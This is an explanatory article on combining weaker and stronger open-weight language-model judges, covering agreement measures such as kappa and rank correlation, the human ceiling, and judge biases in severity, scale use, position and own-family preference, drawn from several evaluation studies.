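# Combining weaker open-weight language-model judges with a stronger one to match expert judgment

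## LLM judges, expert labels and how agreement is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that scores, labels or compares pieces of writing in place of a human evaluator. Researchers and companies use such judges to grade summaries, exam answers, medical advice and, very often, the output of other language models. The main attraction is scale, because human annotation is slow and costly and therefore hard to extend to large evaluations, as Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*. Evaluators who want expert-quality grades therefore tend to collect expert labels on a small sample, find the model that agrees with them best, and let that model grade everything else. An alternative is to add weaker models to that one, forming a panel of several judges whose verdicts on each item the evaluator combines into one.

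### A grading task in two formats

SummEval contains 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 summarisation systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gave the same task to a family of language models. In the prompt, Narayanan described one criterion, supplied the article and the summary, and asked for a single digit. Li and colleagues call this pointwise evaluation. In pairwise evaluation, the judge would instead receive the article with two of its summaries and pick the more coherent one.

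Pairwise comparison suits small differences that are hard to express as a number, but the order of the two texts can sway the verdict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids this bias by scoring each text in its own prompt. Li and colleagues note that a judge may score one text 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. Because scoring and pairwise comparison can give contradictory results, a panel that helps in one format may not help in the other.

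Measured agreement also depends heavily on whose labels serve as the standard. The largest judge that Narayanan tested correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average scores, depending on the criterion, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' average on the same summaries. The two groups apparently rated different things, since expert scores varied with the system that wrote the summary and crowd scores varied mainly with the source article. Careless crowd work does not seem to explain the gap, because each crowd worker's scores correlated above 0.6 with those of the other four. The cause remains open, as this is one dataset and the experts could see each other's earlier scores in a second round. Still, the gap is reason enough to distinguish an expert reference (labels from qualified people) from a human reference (labels from crowd workers).

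### Open-weight judges

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that provided this account.

One reason to judge with such models is their low cost, which *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) identifies as the motive for much of the research on them. Another is privacy, because an evaluator can run the model on local machines without sending patient notes or legal files to an outside company. A third is repeatability, because a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model, while a downloaded copy stays the same. Narayanan also read the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 directly and used the probability-weighted average of the digits as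 the score, which removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Repeatable scores can still be wrong, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* cautions against treating stability as evidence of agreement with people.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months in general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on a common index on December 3, 2026. The open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity.

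These indices are at best a rough guide to judging ability. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of computer-use tasks and found the leading open-weight judges close behind the frontier closed models. Smaller open models accounted for most of the gap between the group averages. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) tested models on checking formal translations of English sentences. The newest proprietary models were the worst judges, and a Llama model, which is open-weight, matched human labels best. A "weaker judge" therefore has to mean one that agrees less with the reference on the task at hand, whatever its size or general reputation.

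### The comparison that matters

The question is whether a panel of the strongest judge and some weaker ones agrees with experts more than the strongest judge does alone. The strongest judge is the one that agrees most with the expert reference on items separate from the test items. Lift is the panel's agreement on the test items minus the strongest judge's.

Many evaluations compare a panel with its average member, which is much easier to beat than its best member. Suppose three judges agree with experts at 0.60, 0.48 and 0.42 on some scale, and their panel reaches 0.56. The panel beats the average of 0.50, but its lift over the best judge is −0.04. The evaluator would have done better to use the first judge alone and save the cost of the other two.

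Using separate items for selection and testing matters because a judge or panel can score highest partly by luck. If an evaluator tries ten judges on the test items and names the top scorer "strongest", part of its lead is chance, and any panel will look worse beside it than it should. If the evaluator tries fifty panels on those items and reports the best, that panel will look better than it should. Whether a weaker judge will help depends on its own score and, to a large degree, on its error correlation with the strongest judge, meaning how strongly the two tend to be wrong on the same items.

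### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who both say "acceptable" most of the time will often match by accident. Cohen's kappa subtracts the accidental part. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, a comparison of 54 LLM judges, give the usual formula:

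κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level, and negative values are worse than chance. Take 100 invented summaries that an expert and a judge each mark as acceptable or unacceptable:

| | Judge: acceptable | Judge: unacceptable | Total |
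|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: acceptable | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Expert: unacceptable | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 summaries, so Pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would say "acceptable" 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the time and "unacceptable" 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the time, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Now suppose the expert and the judge each accept 90 summaries and reject 10, but reject entirely different ones. They still agree on 80 of the 100, even though the judge has accepted every summary the expert rejected. Chance agreement is now 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa falls to −0.11.

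Milder versions of this occur in real data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled medical text, and on one category they agreed often but had a low kappa because one label dominated. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, found a median agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. The medians come from different sets of studies, so the small gap between them does not show how much correcting for chance lowers agreement. With two equally common labels, an agreement of 0.83 would correspond to a kappa of 0.66.

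In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) switched from kappa to a close relative, Scott's pi, after learning of theoretical objections to kappa. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled labels. The practical lesson from their data applies to either statistic: judges that matched people on more than 90% of answers could still misstate a model's overall score by more than 10 points.

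### Near misses and rankings

Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, so a 4 in place of a 5 counts the same as a 1 in place of a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a two-point disagreement is penalised four times as much as a one-point disagreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses a weighted kappa so that 0 against 0.5 counts as a smaller disagreement than 0 against 1.

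Rank correlation ignores the scores' absolute level and asks only whether two raters put the items in the same order. Spearman's version runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). The difference between these measures is easiest to see with a judge that is consistently one point too severe:

| Summary | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's score | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
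| Judge's score | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 1, but percent agreement is zero and kappa is −0.24. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.69 because every miss is small. An evaluator can use this judge's scores as they are to find the best summary, but would at least need to correct them before deciding whether a summary deserves a 4.

Thakur and colleagues found a real case of this kind when judges graded nine models' answers to trivia questions. The small open-weight model Mistral 7B had a Scott's pi of only 0.66 with human graders, but it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Ranking models using 400 answers from each is easier than ranking single answers. A panel can likewise have positive lift on one measure and none on another.

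### The human ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can be shown to perform. The level of agreement among human raters is called the human ceiling. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applies this idea by comparing each judge's kappa, including its margin of error, with the ten pairwise kappas among five human annotators.

In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), professionals wrote 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 yes/no criteria for grading an answer. For 101 of these questions, two experts and three LLM judges each marked which criteria two models' answers met. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. Average kappa with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On macro F1, the experts scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1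 (0.813 to 0.802), so GPT-4.1 is more fairly described as level with an expert than as better than one. The comparison at least uses the same kind of reference for judge and expert, one person's labels. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how using different kinds of reference for the two can make the judge look better than it is.

A judge can score above the human ceiling, the level at which experts agree with each other, because part of human disagreement is noise. If two experts each make occasional mistakes, they disagree when either one is wrong, while a judge that made no mistakes would disagree with an expert only when that expert was wrong. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated noisy annotators who agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16. A simple model trained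 on their labels agreed with them at about 0.35.

In *TripScore* (2025), an evaluation of travel plans, pairs of annotators agreed 71.7% of the time on a three-label task. Let r be the probability that an annotator gives the true label, and assume that mistakes are independent and split evenly between the two wrong labels. Then r² + (1 − r)²/2 = 0.717, which gives r = 0.839. Because of annotator mistakes, even a perfect judge would match an annotator only 83.9% of the time, and a judge whose true accuracy rose by 5 points would gain only about 3.8 points of measured agreement.

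If "yes" and "no" labels are assumed to be equally common in PRBench, the same reasoning gives a perfect judge a kappa of about 0.77, the square root of 0.589. In theory, a panel could therefore improve on GPT-4.1's 0.605. But the calculation assumes that whenever two experts disagree, one of them has made a mistake. Two lawyers may instead have good reasons for reading a criterion differently, in which case there is no true label for a panel to match. Labels from two experts are not enough to tell these cases apart.

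Sampling error also makes gains harder to detect. PRBench averages between 17 and 18 criteria per task, so 101 tasks with two answers each yield roughly 3,500 yes/no grades. Even if these grades were independent, each kappa would be uncertain by nearly 0.03 in either direction, and grades on the same answer are surely related. Testing the panel and the single judge on the same items removes some of that uncertainty, but a gain of 0.01 or 0.02 would still be hard to distinguish from chance. Because the best judges already match the second expert, data like these leave little room to detect any gain from a panel.

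Other datasets have the same problem to different degrees. The task in Judge's Verdict was easier because graders compared each answer with a correct one. Human raters agreed at a kappa of 0.801, and the best of the 54 judges, the open-weight Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.813. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that a judge choosing between two research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while experts matched each other 58% of the time. The comparison used only ten pairs of reports, so the uncertainty range for the judge's figure was 54% to 80%.

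SummEval seems to offer more room for improvement. Narayanan's largest judge had an average correlation of 0.55 with the expert panel, compared with 0.76 between one expert and the other two. The experts took a second look at each other's scores, which probably raised their correlation, so the true room for improvement may be smaller than the gap suggests.

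## How judges of different sizes and families differ

A panel can beat its strongest member only on items where another member gives a different verdict. Judges may differ in how harshly they mark, how much of the scale they use, how heavily they weight each criterion, and how much they favour the first answer or text from their own model family. An evaluator can remove some of these differences with a simple correction, and those differences add little to a panel.

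### Severity

Severity is a rater's tendency to score low whatever the item. Exam researchers measure it with the many-facet Rasch model, which separates the rater's harshness from the quality of the text. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this version to summaries scored from 1 to 5:

log [P(score = c + 1) / P(score = c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater, δ the difficulty of scoring high on the criterion, and τ_c the threshold between scores c and c + 1. Raising ρ by 1 multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 0.37 for every summary. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the order of the thresholds to check whether the scores work as intended. If the step from 3 to 4 is harder than the step from 4 to 5, 4 is never the most likely score, and the scale probably has one score too many.

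Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. All 12 models correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal this 219-point spread. For comparison, the averages of two trained raters who marked the same English essays differed by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%.

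A model's family did not predict how severely it marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked 56 points below the human average and its successor 189 below, a difference of 133 points. Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite differed by 125 points. Rewording the instructions also changed much of the order of severity in English, but left it almost unchanged in Portuguese.

In yes/no tasks, a judge's severity is reflected in whether it more often accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, asked ten models to check answers to 600 difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Wrongly accepted answers made up 44% of the mistakes by DeepSeek V4 Pro and 87% of those by GLM-5.3. A detailed prompt lowered the average share from 81% to 52%. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but this figure is inflated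 because the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts served as the truth for 553 of the 600 items. On the other 47, which the researchers settled by hand, accuracy was about 64%.

A constant difference in severity is easy to correct. The evaluator compares the judge with human marks on a small sample and adds the average gap to all its scores. With 100 human-marked essays, this correction reduced the models' typical error in Sunkavalli's data from 191 points to 160. A harsh judge can therefore improve a panel only through how it distinguishes one essay from another.

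### Use of the scale

Two judges with the same average score can spread their scores differently. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the models marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this compression is a statistical artefact. Essays are in the top fifth partly because the human marked them generously, so a second judge will tend to score them lower even if it uses the whole scale. To avoid this artefact, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's marks and compared the models with the other rater. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in one and reversed in the other. Adding a constant to every score cannot correct compression where it occurs.

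The numbers on the scale also influence the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the ten models rate the toxicity of sentences on four scales, converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7, and compared them with the average rating from members of the public, not experts. On the scale from −3 to 3, the models overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. On the other three scales, the typical bias in either direction was 0.10 to 0.13 points. The researchers suspect that the models read 0 as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic.

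At the extreme, a judge gives every item the same score. Several open-weight models did this in a study of replies to hate speech.

### Twelve open-weight judges of counterspeech

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges a hateful message. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 open-weight models with five experts who had scored such replies. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of six families (Llama, OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Mixtral and Command R), and ranged from 7 to 141 billion parameters. The experts rated relevance, coherence and aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and suitableness (whether someone could post the reply unedited) from 1 to 3.

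Each of the twelve models judged each of the four qualities with three kinds of prompt, making 144 configurations. The first prompt gave only a definition, the second added scored examples, and the third added a list of questions to consider. Researchers usually call the third kind chain-of-thought prompting, but these models could output only a score or label, so they didn't write out any reasoning.

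Alali and colleagues tested all 144 models in three settings. In the pointwise setting, the models scored 1,400 human-written replies one at a time. In the other two, they chose the better of two replies or declared a tie. One of these settings used 454 pairs of replies to the same message, and the other used 7,047 pairs of replies to different messages. The experts had never compared pairs, so the researchers derived the reference answer for each pair from the experts' separate scores.

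Agreement was low throughout. The best pointwise result was a weighted kappa of 0.191, by Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. For pairs, the leading model depended on the quality and on the type of pair:

| Quality | Best judge, same message | Chance bound | Best judge, different messages | Chance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.245 | 0.065 | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.059 | 0.016 |
| Relevance | Mixtral 8×22B, 0.174 | 0.062 | Mixtral 8×22B, 0.107 | 0.016 |
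| Aggressiveness | OLMo 2 32B, 0.159 | 0.082 | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.130 | 0.017 |
| Suitableness | Mistral 7B, 0.035 | 0.063 | OLMo 2 32B, 0.042 | 0.017 |

The figures are kappas measuring agreement with the expert reference. No configuration in any setting scored above the 0.21 to 0.40 range, which a common convention labels "fair". To find the chance bound, the researchers drew random answers 2,000 times and took the upper end of the range that held 95% of the resulting kappas. Of the 144 configurations, 38 exceeded the bound in the pointwise setting, 63 on same-message pairs and 65 on different-message pairs. Chance alone would put only a few above the bound, so many of the models' judgments did reflect something that the experts valued. On suitableness, no configuration exceeded the bound in the pointwise setting or on same-message pairs, and only seven did on different-message pairs.

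A model that beats random answers is not necessarily better than other models. On coherence, the 95% confidence interval for Qwen 2.5 72B ran from 0.198 to 0.301, and Mixtral 8×22B (0.226), Command R 7B (0.218) and OLMo 2 32B (0.214) all scored within that range. On aggressiveness, OLMo 2 32B led the next model by 0.027 on only 263 pairs, and it did not lead on different-message pairs. Each winner was also the best of 36 combinations of model and prompt on the same items, which inflates its score. Mixtral 8×22B's lead on relevance has the most support because it appeared in both types of pair, although both types draw on the same replies. It is plausible that different models are best at different qualities, but this study does not establish it.

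The constant scores came from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 22B and both Command R models, which gave every reply a 1 in 47 of their 48 pointwise configurations, making kappa zero. But when comparing two replies to the same message, Command R 7B agreed with the experts on coherence almost as well as the best judge in the study. Command R+ and Llama 3.1 8B also scored well above the chance bound with at least one prompt. These three models could therefore tell better replies from worse ones to some extent, although their pointwise scores didn't show it. Mistral 22B stayed below the bound on coherence in both formats, so it apparently had little ability to tell more coherent replies from less coherent ones.

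Mixtral 8×7B, by contrast, did better when its separate scores were converted into choices than when it chose directly. With examples in the prompt, its kappa on coherence rose from 0.074 to 0.343. Qwen 2.5 72B also improved, from 0.245 to 0.353, with the definition-only prompt. Neither format was reliably better across all the models, so the strongest judge in one format may not be the strongest in the other.

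The models agreed with each other far more than with the experts. On same-message pairs, OLMo 2 32B had a mean kappa of 0.390 with the other 11 models and 0.107 with the experts. The gap was widest on suitableness, where OLMo's kappa reached 0.746 with Qwen 2.5 72B but never exceeded 0.042 with the experts. Models can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

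Combining the best judge of each quality into a panel might help, but Alali and colleagues tested the models only individually. The models' apparent specialisation may also be partly due to chance.

### Position bias

A judge has position bias if its choice between two answers depends on which comes first. The standard test is to present each pair in both orders and count how often the winner changes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for four open-weight families. The winner changed for 79% of pairs with Gemma 2 as judge, 53% with Yi 1.5, 47% with Llama 3.1 and 42% with Qwen 2.5.

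Some reversals are due to inconsistency alone. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, whatever the order, the two presentations give different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Gemma's 79% is far above this limit. If a judge instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the winner changes whenever it picks the same position twice, so the reversal rate is q² + (1 − q)². A rate of 79% corresponds to a q of about 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below one half, so they are not enough to distinguish mild position bias from ordinary inconsistency.

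The direction of the bias also varies. Awuni and colleagues' judges favoured the first answer overall. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two very small models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, chose the second answer about 80% of the time when comparing answers on specific attributes. Putting judges with opposite biases on a panel would cancel some of the bias, but it would not make their verdicts depend more on what the answers say.

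The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a changed winner as a tie. With Gemma, this leaves a clear verdict on only about a fifth of pairs. Gemma could still help a panel if those verdicts were good, but it would not help decide most pairs.

### Weight given to each criterion

Two judges may agree that one answer is more concise and the other more detailed, yet choose different winners because they weigh those qualities differently. Cao and colleagues studied this with 21 models from seven families, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each model picked the answer it judged better in 50,013 pairs drawn from 17 datasets. In separate prompts, it also judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, empathy or factual accuracy. The researchers repeated every attribute question with the answers swapped and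 kept only the verdicts that stayed the same.

They then predicted each model's overall choices from its attribute verdicts with a logistic regression:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of that attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, b is a constant, and each weight w measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the judge's choice.

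Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges. Estimates from two halves of the data were nearly the same, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between judges was 0.61. If all the judges had the same true weights, estimation error would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94, so noise does not explain the difference. For instance, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to a correct final answer, while Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

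Cao and colleagues argue that judges mostly agree on individual attributes but differ in how they weigh them. Among 19 judges (leaving out the two very small Qwen models), two judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of comparable attribute verdicts. This figure covers only the 22% of cases where both judges had been consistent. Without that filter, using the judges' first answers, they agreed on attributes no more often than on overall winners (76.5% against 76.7%).

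Agreement was also weakest on some of the attributes that matter most. When judges chose different overall winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64% of comparisons and on final-answer correctness in 66%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Different priorities therefore cause some of the disagreement, but judges also disagree about the facts.

Reweighting attributes can partly correct differences in judges' priorities. The researchers kept each model's verdicts on individual attributes but learned new weights for them from each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with those labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset with an unusually strong style pattern reduced the average gain to 4.0 points. The labels mixed human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers, so the gain in agreement with experts could differ.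 A judge with the wrong priorities may still make useful observations, but a fair test of its value would also reweight the strongest judge's verdicts.

### Preference for the judge's own family

Judges also tend to favour text from models in their own family. Awuni and colleagues show that this bias can't be measured just by comparing how often a judge prefers its own family's answers with how often it prefers other families' answers. The comparison confuses favouritism with quality, because a judge whose family writes good answers will prefer them on merit.

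In one experiment, judges from four families compared answers from the same four families, always in both orders. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620, where 1 means winning every comparison, and gave the other families' answers 0.460. This gap of 0.160 overstates the judge's favouritism, because the other three judges also favoured Qwen's answers, giving them 0.544. Comparing judges on the same answers reduces the estimate to 0.076. For Yi, whose answers were weaker, the uncorrected gap was −0.004, and the same correction raised it to 0.076. The corrected figure was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama.

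The preference remained after the researchers controlled for answer length and estimated quality, and for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. Familiarity may explain part of it. The judges assigned about twice as much probability per token (a word or piece of a word) to text from their own family as to other text. Adding this measure to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, since some other property could make the text both more predictable and more appealing.

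An uneven mix of families is a practical problem for a panel. When one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates, the outcome differed from that of a balanced four-family panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Adding a judge from a new family can therefore change results by diluting the preference for a judge's own family, even if the new judge is no better at the task than the existing ones.

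### How far averaging removes bias

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested whether combining judges cancels their biases. They crossed their ten models with three prompts and four scales, giving 120 judge designs for rating sentiment and 120 for toxicity. They then averaged the scores of three designs that used different models. This reduced the average bias by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity compared with a single judge. When the three models shared a prompt and scale, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Adding a second judge reduced bias the most, and adding judges beyond the third made little further difference.

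These reductions are relative to the average single judge, not the best one. Suppose three judges have biases of +0.20, −0.12 and +0.01. Their average bias is +0.03, which is smaller than the average size of their individual biases (0.11) but larger than the third judge's 0.01. Bias here is also averaged over all items, so it can shrink without making any individual score more accurate. An evaluator with some labelled items could get a similar benefit by correcting for how harshly or leniently the best judge scores.

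For averaging to cancel bias, some judges must also be too harsh and others too lenient. All 11 models tested were harsher than the trained raters on all four of Sunkavalli's English essay sets, so any average of the models' scores would also be lower than the raters' scores.

No model was consistently best in the same experiment. Across the 12 combinations of prompt and scale, five different models ranked first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two others. Most of the judges were close in quality, so small changes could reorder them. Still, an evaluator looking for the strongest judge should compare combinations of model, prompt and scale.

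### Whether size or family explains the differences

Size predicts overall agreement with the reference, but only up to a point. The Qwen3.5 models in Cao and colleagues' study show this within one family:

| Parameters (billions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 27 | 122 | 397 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reference labels (%) | 47.9 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

The levelling off may be partly due to the design of the two largest models, which use only 10 and 17 billion of their parameters for any given token. But the pattern extends to other families. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, ranked first among all 21 judges at 72.7%, only about a point ahead of Gemma 4 31B. In the counterspeech study, the larger model of each family agreed more with the experts in 46 of 72 comparisons on same-message pairs. The larger Qwen agreed more in all 12 of its comparisons,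 while the larger Mistral agreed less in 10 of its 12. With just two models per family, either result could reflect the particular models more than their size.

Larger models also agree with each other more. On same-message coherence with the definition-only prompt, OLMo 2 32B's average kappa was 0.717 with the large models and 0.440 with the small ones. A large judge is therefore more likely to disagree with a small judge than with another large one, but the small judge is also more likely to be wrong.

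Model family explains less of the difference between judges than advice about panels suggests. Judges favor text from related models by 3 to 8 points, and some families share priorities. For example, the three Qwen3.5 models from 27 to 397 billion parameters gave the most weight to the same three attributes, while the Gemma models differed. But severity can differ as much between versions of one model as between models from different companies. In the coherence comparison, OLMo 2 32B agreed more with Qwen 2.5 7B (0.657) than with OLMo 2 7B (0.461).

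Comparing individual models, each with a particular prompt and rating scale, is therefore more useful than comparing sizes or families. An evaluator can use size to rule out very weak candidates and family to avoid favouritism, but still has to measure how each candidate behaves on the task.

### Understanding, scale use and noise

When two judges disagree about an item, they may understand it differently, use the scale differently, or be inconsistent. Sunkavalli's repeated marking gives a rough idea of how much each contributes. In the Brazilian scores, about 60% of the variation came from real differences between essays and topics that the judges agreed on. Differences in how severely judges marked accounted for 17%, stable disagreements about particular essays for 14%, and changes when the same judge marked the same essay again for 8%.

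That last 8% is noise. Averaging several judges reduces it, but so does asking the strongest judge several times or turning off its random sampling. A judge's severity is part of how it uses the scale, and a small set of human marks can correct for it.

The 14% is the most promising part for a panel because it contains any differences in understanding, but it also contains some further differences in scale use. A judge that avoids extreme scores will consistently score weak essays higher and strong essays lower than other judges do. This looks like disagreement about particular essays even if all the judges rank them in the same order. The rest may be insight or a mistake that the judge makes every time. To tell which, an evaluator needs expert labels to check whether the weaker judge's verdict helps predict them once the stronger judge's verdict is known.

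## What agreement between models shows about a judge

Inter-model agreement, meaning how closely judges' verdicts match, can be high even when the verdicts are wrong. The counterspeech judges in the previous section agreed well with one another but poorly with experts. Many evaluators still treat agreement as a sign that verdicts are right, because expert labels are expensive and having a second model grade the same items costs very little.

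### The argument from agreement

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Several judges give the same verdict on an item.
2. Each judge is right more often than not.
3. The judges err independently, so a mistake by one judge on an item does not make a mistake by another more likely.

If all three hold, the shared verdict is probably right. Suppose two judges are each right on 80% of yes/no items and err independently. Both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of items, and their shared verdict is right on 0.64/0.68 = 94% of those.

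The verdicts alone cannot establish the second premise. Two judges that are each right 20% of the time would also agree on 68% of items, and they would be wrong on 94% of the items they agreed on.

The third premise is usually false for language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different companies.

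When judges tend to make the same errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is less trustworthy. If the two 80%-accurate judges had an error correlation of 0.5, they would agree on 84% of items instead of 68%, but their shared verdicts would be right 86% of the time instead of 94%.

In an extreme case, two panels can have identical inter-model agreement and opposite accuracy. Imagine two panels of three judges, each marking its own set of eight answers as good (G) or bad (B). By coincidence, both panels produce the same pattern of verdicts:

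| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | G | G | G | G | B | B | B | B |
| Judge 2 | G | G | G | G | B | B | B | G |
| Judge 3 | G | G | G | B | B | B | B | B |
| Expert on the first panel's answers | G | G | G | G | B | B | B | B |
| Expert on the second panel's answers | B | B | B | B | G | G | G | G |

Within each panel, pairs of judges agree on 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. The first panel's verdicts match the expert's on 22 of the 24 comparisons, and the second panel's match on only 2. The second panel's judges might favor long answers in a set where the long answers are padded with mistakes. Kappa would not reveal this problem, because it corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes.

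### Three kinds of agreement

Real judges are seldom this bad, so the practical question is how much their agreement with each other overstates their agreement with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, measured this on two sets of questions and answers in Indian languages. The researchers used 42 judges: 15 existing models, and 27 variants they made from three open-weight models by further training or by adding examples to the prompt.

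The more informative set, Real-World Cultural QA, has 1,182 answers in eight languages to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people independently rated each answer. Mukherjee and colleagues do not describe the raters as subject experts, so their ratings are a human reference rather than an expert one. Five models rated the same answers: GPT-4, Grok 4 and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B.

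The raters and models scored answers on three criteria. Task quality is whether the answer does what the question requires, and the researchers treat it as checkable. They class the other two as subjective. Linguistic acceptability is whether the answer reads naturally to a native speaker, and hallucination is whether it contains unsupported content. The label is surprising for hallucination, since whether a claim has support is usually a factual matter, but the human raters agreed on it no better than on linguistic acceptability.

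| Criterion | Model with model | Model with human | Human with human | Model–human as share of human–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Each figure is the average correlation between two individual raters. On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with each other almost exactly as much as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% as high as people's agreement with each other. An evaluator who saw only the agreement between models might conclude that the models could replace the people.

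Agreement between the models was some guide to their agreement with people, since both were highest on task quality. But it overstated agreement with people on every criterion. The gap was 0.11 for both task quality and hallucinations.

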